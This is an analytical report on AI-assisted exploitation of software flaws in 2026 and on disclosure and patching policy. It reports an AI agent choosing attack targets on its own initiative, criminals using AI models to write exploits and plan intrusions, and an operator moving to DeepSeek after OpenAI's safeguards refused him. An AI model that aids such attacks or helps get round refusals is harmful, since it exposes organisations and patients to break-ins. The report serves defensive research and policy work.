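| Microsoft links attacks to ransomware groups | 26 April | 49 | No confirmed ransomware use by early September | |

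The security firm Darktrace saw the 2023 attacks begin at about the same time. *Cutting Through the Noise* (Lister, 2023) reports break-ins among Darktrace's customers from mid-April, some of which led to cryptocurrency mining. The two groups named in ITPro's *Microsoft links PaperCut server attacks to Cl0p, LockBit ransomware* were established criminal operations. According to the FBI and CISA, a third group, Bl00dy, attacked schools in early May.

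The time to the first attack shown in the table fell from 36 days in 2023 to below zero in 2026, mainly because of who found the flaws first. In 2023 researchers found them and told the company privately, so customers had five weeks to install the fix before the attacks began. In 2026 attackers found them first. AI may have helped them, but there is no public evidence either way.

The time from the first known attack to widespread attacks is a fairer comparison. In 2023, several groups, including ransomware gangs, joined in within 13 days of the first known attack. In 2026, the AI-assisted campaign began six days after it. A difference of a week is small and could easily come from the choices of a few criminals.

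PaperCut's chief executive says that much of the damage in 2023 came after details of the flaw became public and other groups started using it. For the first 48 hours, the company therefore published little about how the 2026 flaws worked. This may have delayed some attackers, but the company could not hide the patch, and the operator's agents started by studying it. Other researchers had also published details by then.

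The vendor's response changed more than the attackers' speed did. PaperCut took 57 days to fix the flaws that Trend Micro had reported privately, but less than a day to release an emergency patch in 2026. It skipped some of its normal tests to do so, and the early patches broke some customers' login systems. After the 2023 attacks, the company had also added a way to send emergency notices through the software.

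The 2026 attack also required two flaws and a long series of steps, so it was probably harder to reproduce, but criminals already knew from 2023 that PaperCut servers were worth attacking. Two cases are too few to separate these influences from the effect of AI. They show only that an operator with a DeepSeek model went from reading an advisory to attacking hundreds of organisations in less than a day.

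Attacks on old flaws had continued in the meantime. According to Patch Day Alert's *PaperCut's other bug just became a ransomware vector again* (2026), a ransomware group was exploiting the second of the 2023 flaws, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue in April 2026. PaperCut had fixed it more than three years earlier.

Other attacks in the same week of 2026 are a closer comparison than the 2023 attacks because they involved the same flaws and patches. watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* (2026) reports that attackers first exploited the firm's decoy PaperCut servers at about 18:00 UTC on 30 August. The AI-assisted operator started work almost 21 hours later.

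One of those attackers tried to install a hidden program at 02:51 the next morning and failed, then corrected the mistake and succeeded 52 minutes later. Someone then explored the server by hand, with pauses between commands that suggest a person reading the results. watchTowr did not see how this attacker wrote the exploit, so AI may have helped with that too. But a person working by hand was inside a PaperCut server 11 hours before the operator's agents read the advisory.

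## Three other attacks that used AI

Earlier in 2026, one criminal group used AI to write a zero-day exploit, another attacker used it in break-ins that needed no exploit, and a third let an AI agent choose what to attack.

### The zero-day Google reported in May

On 11 May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that its threat researchers believed attackers had developed with AI. Well-known cybercriminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. The exploit targeted a popular open-source program, which Google did not name, for managing computers through a web browser. It bypassed the second step of a two-step login, so the criminals would also have needed a valid password for each victim.

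John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the attackers had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation" (CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*). Google alerted law enforcement and the vendor, which fixed the flaw. According to Fortune (2026), this disrupted the operation before it caused any damage.

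Google's own report says only that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use". Another possible reason is that the exploit did not work properly. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use, though Google's report doesn't mention them. If SiliconANGLE is right, the criminals had an exploit but had not finished packaging it. The article doesn't say whether a person or the AI model made the errors.

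Google did not say when the criminals found the flaw or how long they took to write the exploit, so the case doesn't show how much time AI saved them. It is still evidence that criminals use AI for this work.

### How Google recognised AI in the code

Google's researchers said they had "high confidence" that AI had helped the criminals both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. They based this on the code, which was full of tutorial-style explanations, had detailed help menus, and followed a tidy textbook style. It also included an invented severity score. Security organisations normally publish such scores when they disclose a flaw, but this flaw was still secret, and a criminal has little reason to rate it.

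Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, reviewed the findings before Google published them. He called them "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene" in the New York Times' *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw* (2026), but warned that it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote code. Hultquist told the newspaper that Google had other evidence, which he would not discuss, so outsiders can't judge the full case.

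The strength of the published evidence depends on how often people write code with the same features. Suppose nine in ten AI-written exploits have these features, and three in a hundred human-written ones do. An investigator who initially believes that one exploit in ten is AI-written should then be about 77% sure that this one is. If one in ten human-written exploits has the features, the figure drops to 50%. These rates are invented, and Google did not publish real ones.

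The code's style is much weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. A person could find a flaw by hand, then have a model write or just tidy up the exploit, and the code would look the same. Google's researchers also point out that the flaw came from a developer's mistaken assumption, a kind of mistake that language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners often miss. That makes AI discovery plausible, but human reviewers find such mistakes too.

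Google's report expresses high confidence that AI helped find the flaw, but CyberScoop wrote that Google had yet to determine whether AI had found it. The Times quoted the report as saying that the criminals "likely" used AI, though the word "likely" does not appear in the version on Google's website. The safest reading is that AI probably helped write the exploit and may have helped find the flaw.

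Attackers can also remove this kind of evidence by deleting the comments and the invented score. The Unmitigated Risk blog post *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* notes that Google recognised the exploit by its "obvious tells". Investigators would have had much less reason to suspect AI if the criminals had cleaned up the code.

### More than 600 FortiGate devices

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. Organisations use these devices, made by the security company Fortinet, to protect their networks and let staff connect remotely. Amazon's threat researchers gave a first-hand account in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published on 20 February according to the security firm Field Effect. They believe the attacker was one person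 or a small group seeking money, with low to medium technical skill and no known link to a government.

Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices. The owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote most of the software and planned the attacks, while the other helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. The plans included time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model a complete map of a victim's network and working passwords, and asked how to get further in. Amazon's researchers say that so much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team.

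The attacker copied the devices' settings, found more passwords in them, and used those passwords to enter the networks behind the devices. At several organisations, the attacker took the password database for the whole network. The attacker also tried to reach backup servers, which is often a step towards ransomware, but Amazon does not report any ransomware. The number of organisations affected is uncertain because some owned several of the devices and others may have relied on a device that an outside company managed for them.

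This case is evidence about deployment because the attacker got in without anyone having to find a flaw, write an exploit or package it. There was no disclosure or fix from which to measure a time to exploit, and even a complete record of exploited vulnerabilities would leave out these 600 break-ins. A patch would not have prevented them, but better passwords and a second login step probably would have.

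The attacker tried to exploit known flaws in other software but mostly failed. According to the attacker's notes, some systems were patched and some flaws did not affect the version in use. Amazon reports that the attacker could not fix failed exploits or find another approach when a plan went wrong. The notes on one victim describe its most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually abandoned such targets for easier ones.

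Amazon's researchers believe the campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team, but they had no similar attacker without AI for comparison. The number of break-ins is weak evidence that AI made a difference, because criminals have automated password guessing for decades. In 2016, the Mirai malware used factory-set passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices. AI probably helped more once the attacker was inside a network, where the work varied from one victim to the next.

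Even so, the campaign is better evidence that AI can help people with limited skills than the known ARTEX and Cairn attacks are. In CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Amazon's security chief said that AI was making "certain types of attacks" available to less sophisticated attackers, and in this campaign only the easy attacks worked.

Amazon knows about the AI services because the attacker left AI-written plans, software and victims' data unprotected on a server anyone could reach. Its researchers also noticed signs of AI in the code, such as comments that just repeated the names of functions. The plans are much stronger evidence than the code's style because they show what the attacker used AI for.

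### An agent that chose its own targets

Unit 42 investigated a Chinese-speaking operator, based in Zhuhai, who left more of the decisions to AI. The operator, a self-described security researcher, had already built a service that collected news of serious flaws from 17 sources and used a DeepSeek model to select the ones that looked exploitable. For attacks, the operator ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source framework for AI agents, and sent it instructions through Telegram.

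Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from 7 May 2026. The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because of how the owner had configured the installation. The agent then decided on its own that Langflow was not worth more effort. It compared ten families of products, searched GitHub for popular exploit code, and settled on n8n, a program that automates office tasks.

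| Stage of the n8n search | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Installations found worldwide | 647,017 |
| Installations found in China | 25,209 |
| Addresses in the agent's sample | About 100 |
| Addresses it checked | About 40 |
| Vulnerable versions it found | 3 |
| Successful break-ins | 0 |

The public exploit worked only on installations with a particular configuration, which none of the three had. The agent identified this after it had chosen n8n and started looking for victims. It then scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations and found none it could exploit.

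The agent listed the exploit code's 258 GitHub stars as one reason for choosing n8n. Peterson found that fake exploits attract few stars, so choosing by star count was a sensible way to avoid them. But a popular, real exploit can still fail on most machines that run the software.

Unit 42's researchers argue that the agent nearly succeeded, and that targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. They also say it did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems too generous for a check of about 40 addresses, which ordinary scanning software can also do quickly. More unusually, the agent abandoned one product and picked another without being told to, as far as the recovered log shows.

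The operator had better results when working by hand. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and autonomous attacks and confirmed 14 successes, all from the manual ones. The operator stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. These successes amount to about 3% of the known targets, but the true number may be higher because the operator had deleted a list of other machines. One target was a government body in Malaysia, which the operator attacked for several days while adjusting the method.

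AI may also have helped with the manual attacks. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's Codex in folders for developing exploits. The operator had limited the storage of Codex's responses, so no conversations survived that would show what Codex did.

### Refusals and the choice of DeepSeek

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also closed an account it believed belonged to the operator. The operator had tried Anthropic's Claude Code too, but the surviving records contain only connection tests and a request to install software, so they don't show whether Claude would have refused to help with an attack.

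Unit 42's researchers think these controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek, which had fewer safeguards. OpenAI's refusals make that plausible. Convenience may also have mattered, because the operator could connect to DeepSeek directly but used an intermediary to reach Codex and Claude Code. The operator had also set up several other Chinese models, apparently to compare them.

This operator used DeepSeek's own online service, although the company also releases its models' weights. DeepSeek could therefore have refused the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did. It could not have done either if the operator had run a downloaded copy.

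The agent exposed the operation by making the whole home folder available on the internet when the operator told it to share files. The folder included target lists, passwords for AI services, and session logs. The operator had been careful in other ways, such as emptying folders of exploits after using them.

### What still needed skill

| Case | What AI did | What people did | Confirmed result |
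|---|---|---|---|
| Administration tool | Helped write the exploit and perhaps find the flaw | Planned mass exploitation | No known damage |
| FortiGate | Wrote software and attack plans | Directed the campaign and ran standard attack tools | Break-ins at more than 600 devices |
| Unit 42's operator | Chose products and targets, then tried public exploits | Carried out the successful attacks | Data from three organisations and commands run on 11 other systems, none by the agent |

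In the FortiGate and Unit 42 cases, AI did work that would otherwise have taken a programmer or researcher many hours. It was less useful when a target differed from what the attacker expected. The FortiGate attacker could not solve such problems and looked for easier victims, while Unit 42's operator could solve some by hand. The criminals in Google's case may have had a similar problem, if errors did spoil their exploit.

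This weakness may not last long. Less than four months after the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agents in the PaperCut campaign, which also used a DeepSeek model, were finding and fixing the causes of their own failures. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November, Google had seen an AI framework turn flaws into working attacks on real targets without human help.

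The three cases are useful for judging what kinds of people AI helps and how many targets those people can handle. They can't be used to measure the time from a flaw's discovery to a finished tool, because Google published no such dates, the FortiGate break-ins involved no flaw, and Unit 42's agent relied on exploits other people had already written.

### Attacks that mistakes bring to light

Amazon and Unit 42 learned how the attackers used AI because a person or an agent left files exposed. Blackpoint learned much of what it knows about the PaperCut operator the same way. Attackers who protect their files are less likely to appear in such detailed accounts, and they may also be more skilled.

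Known cases could understate how often AI-assisted attacks succeed if careless attackers are both more likely to fail and more likely to be discovered. Suppose careful attackers run 800 of 1,000 AI-assisted operations and succeed 60% of the time, while careless attackers run the other 200 and succeed 10% of the time. Half of all the operations then succeed. If investigators discover 5% of the careful operations and 50% of the careless ones, they will know of 140 cases, of which only about 24% succeeded.

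The bias can also favor capable attackers, because victims are more likely to call in investigators after a successful attack and security companies have more reason to publish a dramatic case than a dull one. Google's report for the third quarter of 2026 drew on Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of attackers, and activity that its platforms detected, according to CyberInsider. It describes criminals who used AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. Those agents look far more capable than Unit 42's, but incident-response work tends to miss attacks that fail early.

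AI companies have a different kind of evidence, their customers' requests. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test proof-of-concept exploits. This could considerably speed up packaging exploits into tools, since testing is a large part of that work. But the requests may not show whether the exploits worked or who the group used them against.

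In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist says he now assumes that all attackers use AI in some way. If so, investigators learn little from finding signs of AI in an exploit unless they can also establish which part of the work AI did. Counting the exploits with obvious signs would be a poor way to follow the trend, since the count could fall just because attackers had learned to remove those signs from their code.

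## Disclosure rules and three cases from 2026

Coordinated disclosure works well if hardly anyone else finds the flaw during the embargo and if publication helps defenders more than attackers. AI could make both conditions less likely to hold, because more people can find the same flaw and attackers can act sooner on what the vendor publishes.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

In the RAND study of one group's secret exploits, outsiders disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365), where *r* is the yearly rate. At 5.7% a year, that is about 1.4% over a 90-day embargo. The other rates in the table are hypothetical.

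| Found by someone else within a year | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 17% | 32% | 43% |

A vendor with 200 flaws under a 90-day embargo should expect others to find about three of them at the 5.7% rate and about 31 at the 50% rate. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Even if the rate stayed at 5.7%, ten times as many secret flaws would mean ten times as many rediscoveries.

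The rate has probably risen, since people who run the same models on the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws. Silvanovich writes that the risk has grown but gives no figure. The roughly 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's open-source scan fit this view, but they can't be converted into a yearly rate, because some of those flaws may have been known before the scan.

The risk may also be higher at the start of an embargo. The Harvard study's figures imply that at least 6.5% of Chrome flaws had a second finder within about 30 days, which is more than the table gives for that period at a rate of 50% a year. If rediscoveries still cluster in the first month, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would prevent fewer of them than the table suggests. But those second finders reported the flaws, and a rediscovery endangers users only when the second finder is an attacker.

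### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP. An outside audit in 2024 found one of the two flaws later known as PHP2Shell (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and every possible fix risked breaking existing websites or add-ons, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled. In August 2026 an AI-assisted review showed that attackers could take over servers. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported this on 11 August, and fixing the problem became the top priority for the PHP Foundation's security team.

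| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif's researcher reports the flaws |
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit them on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 19 October | Rumours appear on social media |
| 20 October | A user of the Hacker News forum leaks some details |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | The PHP Foundation releases the fixes |
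| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws as exploited |
| 28 October, 05:14 | First confirmed success against a GreyNoise decoy |

The attempt on 17 October came on day 67 of the embargo. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website (Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). If someone leaked the information, telling fewer people might have prevented the attempt, but if the attacker found the flaws independently, only an earlier fix would have helped.

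A leak is plausible because many people knew by then. Software distributors had received the patch in advance so that their customers could update at once. The foundation says that Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and that one distributor, Chainguard, released software containing the fix hours before everyone else. Chainguard did not answer The Record's request for comment.

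Several groups found the flaws, but perhaps not independently. Greig reports that OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them, while Poireault describes Calif and Wiz as working with an OpenAI project. The case is therefore weak evidence of a higher rediscovery rate.

Cloudflare counted thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). The total soon reached millions.

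Very few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. On 23 October dozens of experts told The Record that they knew of no successful attack, and that most public exploit code worked only under laboratory conditions (Greig, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026). Security researcher Marcus Hutchins thought that many companies reporting "exploitation" were only counting attempts with code that did not work. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports more than 209,000 attempts by 28 October and two confirmed successes, both from the same internet address. Some of those attempts may not have reached a vulnerable decoy, so these figures don't give a success rate.

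The PHP flaws would probably be recorded as zero-days with a time to exploit of minus 4 days, because CISA counts even failed attempts against decoys as exploitation. But the first successful attack GreyNoise confirmed came almost a week after the fix, so defenders had more time than that figure suggests.

Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after hitting targets in four countries. Two days later, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". Both can be true, because a capable group can break into selected targets with an exploit that fails on most websites.

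Publication helped defenders a lot in those first days. French public bodies, the University of Vienna and many others took their websites offline until they could install the fix. But the foundation no longer supports versions older than 8.2, and Cisco Talos estimates that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Attackers who build a reliable exploit later will still find plenty of targets.

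### The rumour about an OCaml library

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor, maintains cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw that someone had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. He then asked his own AI agents to look for similar flaws in the same code. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and that his agent wrote a working exploit for a test server in under a minute.

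The agent had more to go on than the word "rumour" suggests. It started with the code to search and the type of mistake to look for, so most of the searching was already done. Madhavapeddy also doesn't report trying the same search without the hint. If the model would have found the flaws anyway, the danger came from its ability, and the rumour made little difference.

Even so, this hint is much smaller than the written descriptions GPT-4 needed in 2024. A maintainer might easily reveal as much in a chat channel or a question to a colleague. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes programmer Simon Willison, who concludes that such rapid discovery appears incompatible with the way open-source projects handle embargoes.

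Madhavapeddy may also have seen real attackers respond to his fix. He posted it publicly for review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his web server received probes that matched the flaw. He takes this as a sign that automated systems are monitoring public code for fixes.

That may be right, but scanners constantly test web servers for common mistakes, and this flaw was a common one. A count of similar probes from the days before the fix would show whether those ten minutes were unusual. The probes also came after a public fix, so they aren't evidence that attackers had acted on a rumour.

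### The OpenEMR flaws of November 2026

An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, a free software package for medical records. More than 100 CVE records for it appeared in November 2026. VulnCheck, which can issue CVE records and also tracks attacks, published many of these records in batches on 8 and 13 November. It also put vulnerable copies of OpenEMR online in seven countries as decoys, and the first attacks on them came on 9 November (Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*).

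Attackers were using five OpenEMR flaws against the decoys within 24 hours of the first batch. By 27 November VulnCheck had recorded 1,053 attacks on eight flaws, six of them new. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and 637 of the attacks were part of a spike on 17 November. Some attackers went beyond harmless scanning, stealing database passwords and installing programs that would let them return.

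A clinic that first heard of the flaws from the CVE records had at most a day to react. It is less certain that publication prompted the attacks, because VulnCheck says it put the vulnerable copies online only after the first batch came out and so could have missed earlier attacks. The evidence that the attackers used AI is weaker still, since Baines says only that their tools were "purpose-built (or AI-built)".

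None of the OpenEMR flaws was in CISA's catalogue by 4 December. VulnCheck knew of attacks on eight because it had deliberately set up real, vulnerable copies of OpenEMR. Attackers used six of the roughly 100 new flaws, a far higher share than the 1.4% in VulnCheck's general statistics, but few programs get this much attention. Attackers may be using many flaws in other specialised software that nobody is monitoring.

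Disclosing many flaws together lets a clinic fix them in one round of updates, but it also lets attackers pick the easiest ones to exploit. A large batch therefore helps clinics that update quickly and exposes those that update late to several usable attacks at once.

### Disclosure rules in 2025 and 2026

Project Zero changed its disclosure rules on 13 November 2026. Since 2021 it had given vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw, then usually waited 30 days after the fix before publishing details, so that users could update. It now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. This period will fall to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and to 30 days from 3 January 2028.

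| Vendor releases its fix on | Old rule | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Details on day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Details on day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 71, as with PHP | Details on day 101 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

For now, the change keeps details secret for longer when a vendor fixes a flaw quickly. If a vendor released a fix on day 20, Project Zero used to publish the details on day 50. It now waits until day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier release. This is in tension with Silvanovich's argument that secrecy after a fix has little value because attackers can study the patch at once. She also favors a fixed date because Project Zero now reports too many flaws to keep negotiating over each one, and a single date is easy to automate.

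If Project Zero finds attackers using a flaw against real users, it publishes after 7 days. It can delay publication to prevent widespread harm, but has done so only five times in 12 years (Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). The PHP flaws would have been a strong candidate for a delay if Project Zero had reported them under a 60-day rule.

Since 2025 Project Zero has also announced the vendor, product and report date of each flaw soon after reporting it. Naming a large product gives an attacker's AI agent a far vaguer hint than the rumour Madhavapeddy's agent had, and attackers already assume that such products contain undiscovered flaws. The same announcement about a small library would be riskier.

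AI companies have set their own disclosure terms for the flaws their models find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it promised to publish details of its unpatched findings within 135 days of each report (90 days plus a further 45). OpenAI's disclosure policy of June 2025 deliberately set no fixed deadline. Both companies give vendors more time than Project Zero now does, although both are among those finding flaws fastest.

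Open-source projects have no single disclosure rule. The private mailing list that warns Linux distributors about coming fixes has long limited embargoes to 14 days. Maintainers of smaller projects usually prepare a fix in private, tell the users they know of and then publish an advisory. Working in private was difficult for Madhavapeddy because he wanted other people to check his fix, and the easiest way to get that help was to show it to everyone.

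CISA's September 2026 framework, which is headed a "quality era" for the CVE programme, covers the CVE records that announce flaws but does not address how long a flaw should stay secret. Greig reports that CISA had counted more than 67,000 new records so far in 2026 and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of the year. Lbath and colleagues' count had nearly reached that total by the end of October. Poor records slow defenders down more when there are so many to sort through, whatever the length of the embargo.

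### Shorter embargoes

If AI raised the yearly rediscovery rate to 50%, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would lower the chance of rediscovery from about 16% to 5.5%. Users would also get the fix two months earlier if the vendor met the deadline.

If the vendor misses the deadline, publishing a flaw can do more harm than keeping it secret until the fix is ready. The PHP fix took 71 days. At a rediscovery rate of 50% a year, keeping the flaws secret from day 60 to day 71 would have added about a 2% chance that someone else found them. Publishing on day 60 would have told every attacker about them 11 days before the fix.

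A shorter deadline therefore helps mainly by making vendors work faster, and there is some reason to think they can. The PHP developers had put off fixing one of the two flaws since 2024, then fixed both in ten weeks once they understood the danger. PaperCut released its emergency patch even faster, but soon had to replace it. Neither case shows that a vendor can do careful work at that speed for hundreds of flaws.

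When Project Zero consulted vendors, they also objected that staff might fix a flaw with a deadline before a more dangerous one that had none, and that vendors who could not possibly meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore lowering the limit in stages. The schedule is still demanding, since the median fix for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative takes more than 90 days.

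### Holding back details and exploit code

Vendors can publish a fix and a warning without explaining how the flaw works, as PaperCut did for 48 hours. This does little harm when attackers can't work out the rest quickly. The objection is that the fix itself reveals the flaw, and in laboratory tests, models have built exploits from fixes within hours. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, calling this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

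The PHP case suggests that this model is too pessimistic for difficult flaws. Attackers had the fix, a leaked video, public exploit code and good reason to hurry, yet GreyNoise saw no successful attacks for almost a week. By 23 October VulnCheck had found a way past the main obstacle on normally configured servers, but it knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do the same. Withholding that method would probably deny some attackers a working tool for days, long enough for a well-prepared organisation to update.

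Withholding details also hurts defenders, who need them to judge how urgent a fix is, search their records for earlier break-ins and write rules that detect attacks. A vendor can share the details privately with security companies, but the leaks during the PHP embargo show that secrets are hard to keep among many organisations.

Delaying exploit code is easier to justify than hiding every detail. After the PHP fixes came out, new exploit code appeared within hours, and attackers tried it on Amazon's decoys almost immediately. Most defenders can install an update without running an exploit. Those who need one, such as professional testers, could get it a few weeks later or under a private agreement.

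A delay would do least to stop attackers who can write their own code, with or without AI. It also works only if every researcher waits, since one who publishes early makes the code available to everyone. And if the code is already circulating, holding back a tested version leaves administrators with only broken and malicious copies. A short delay after the fix is released seems reasonable for flaws that are hard to exploit, but it would achieve little for simple web flaws that a model can exploit from a description.

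### Releasing fixes before explaining them

A vendor can also release a fix and explain it only once most users have it. This suits software that updates itself. Madhavapeddy points to Google, which builds small, frequent updates into products such as Chrome so that fixes reach users directly. Attackers can still study such an update, but many of their targets will have installed it by the time they finish.

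Most server software doesn't work this way. Madhavapeddy can't update the programs that use his library, because other people build and run them. An administrator who sees an unexplained update may leave it for the next maintenance period, since any change to a working system carries some risk. Someone has to warn administrators that the update is urgent, and attackers learn this from the same warning.

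Open-source projects have a further problem because their fixes are often public before users can install them. Epoch AI's test with GLM-5.3 depended on this gap in Firefox. Keeping the fix private until release would close the gap, but fewer people could then check the work. Chainguard's early release, as the PHP Foundation describes it, protected its own customers first and left everyone else waiting while attackers could study the finished fix.

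A commenter on Schneier's post summarises Madhavapeddy's proposals as private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", which means blocking attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. Virtual patching can protect organisations that can't update, as a web firewall did for at least one target of the PaperCut campaign. But whoever writes the blocking rule has to know what to block, and the rule can reveal the flaw.

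### Capable models for defenders first

The PHP flaws show why giving defenders a strong model first, as Project Glasswing did, might help more than any change to the embargo. The PHP developers had known of one flaw for two years without fixing it, and an AI-assisted review gave them the missing evidence that it was dangerous. An attacker with a similar model could have discovered this first, and the developers would then have started work on a fix during the attack.

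Madhavapeddy's experience is the best argument against the way companies now restrict access. He was not a member of Glasswing, so Claude Fable refused to examine his library for flaws, and he used DeepSeek's model instead. The restriction briefly delayed a legitimate maintainer and would not have stopped an attacker, who could also have used DeepSeek. A programme for defenders has to include the people who maintain small but widely used libraries, and checking who they are takes time.

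Earlier access also produces more reports for the same maintainers to handle. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a 2026 paper that Madhavapeddy quotes, argues that the main limit is now how fast defenders can check reports, fix flaws and release the fixes. He agrees because, in his own work, writing a fix that breaks nothing else takes more effort than finding the flaw. Earlier access would therefore help most if it came with money or staff for repairs, and if the model also wrote and tested fixes.

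## Patching deadlines and how long fixes take

After a vendor releases a fix, most organisations that run the software take weeks to install it, even when attackers are already using the flaw. The largest recent set of figures is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines records from more than 13,000 organisations. The figures cover flaws that scanning tools found on these organisations' machines and that are listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, including old flaws.

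| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that an organisation fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws that it fixed on none | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to fix a flaw on every machine | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of listed flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share still open after 28 days, counting each machine separately | 27% | 35% |

The median may have risen less than it appears to in the table. GreyNoise's summary of Verizon's previous report gives a median of 32 days for routers, firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network, and 38 days for all listed flaws. If the new figure covers all listed flaws, the like-for-like increase is 5 days rather than 11. The fall from 38% to 26% isn't affected, because the 38% already covered all listed flaws.

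The median also seems to include only flaws that organisations finished fixing. They finished fixing only about a quarter of the listed flaws, so a typical one probably stays open on at least one machine for much longer than 43 days.

The figures in the last row come from the security firm Qualys, which has more than a billion records covering four years. In each year, 60% to 70% of the flaws were still open after a week. About 9% of those from 2025, or 47 million, looked likely to stay open indefinitely.

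Organisations patched more in 2025 than in 2024, but they had much more to patch. Qualys's count of listed flaws on individual machines rose by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. The shares in the table imply that organisations fixed about 216 million of these within 28 days in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59%. These figures end before the 2026 surge in disclosures, which probably added to the work.

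Verizon suggests that the first-week figure may be close to a natural limit on how fast organisations can patch. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by Qualys researcher Saeed Abbasi (2026), goes further and argues that more staff and tools won't close the gap and that organisations need automated repairs, a view that suits a company selling security software. Some improvement is possible without automated repairs, because the share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024 before rising again. An organisation that can't fix everything faster can also still fix a few urgent flaws in a day.

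### How many systems an earlier attack reaches

Suppose 10,000 servers have the same flaw, and their owners patch at roughly the pace in Verizon's report, so 65% are still unpatched on day 7 and 35% on day 28. An attacker tries to exploit each server once.

| When the attacker tries the servers | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| All on day 28 | 3,500 |
| All on day 7 | 6,500 |
| All on day 0 | 10,000 |
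| Evenly from day 0 to day 28 | About 5,800 |

Attacking on day 7 instead of day 28 gives the attacker 3,000 more vulnerable servers, or about 140 for each day saved. Attacking on day 0 instead of day 7 adds another 3,500, or 500 for each day. Saving a day is therefore worth more to an attacker who is already fast.

The last row assumes that the number of vulnerable servers falls steadily between the known points. An attacker who has an exploit on day 0 but takes four weeks to work through the servers finds fewer of them vulnerable than one who attacks them all on day 7. Faster exploit writing therefore increases harm most when attackers can also run the exploit against many victims quickly, as the PaperCut operator did. It makes no difference to the roughly 900 servers that would stay vulnerable indefinitely.

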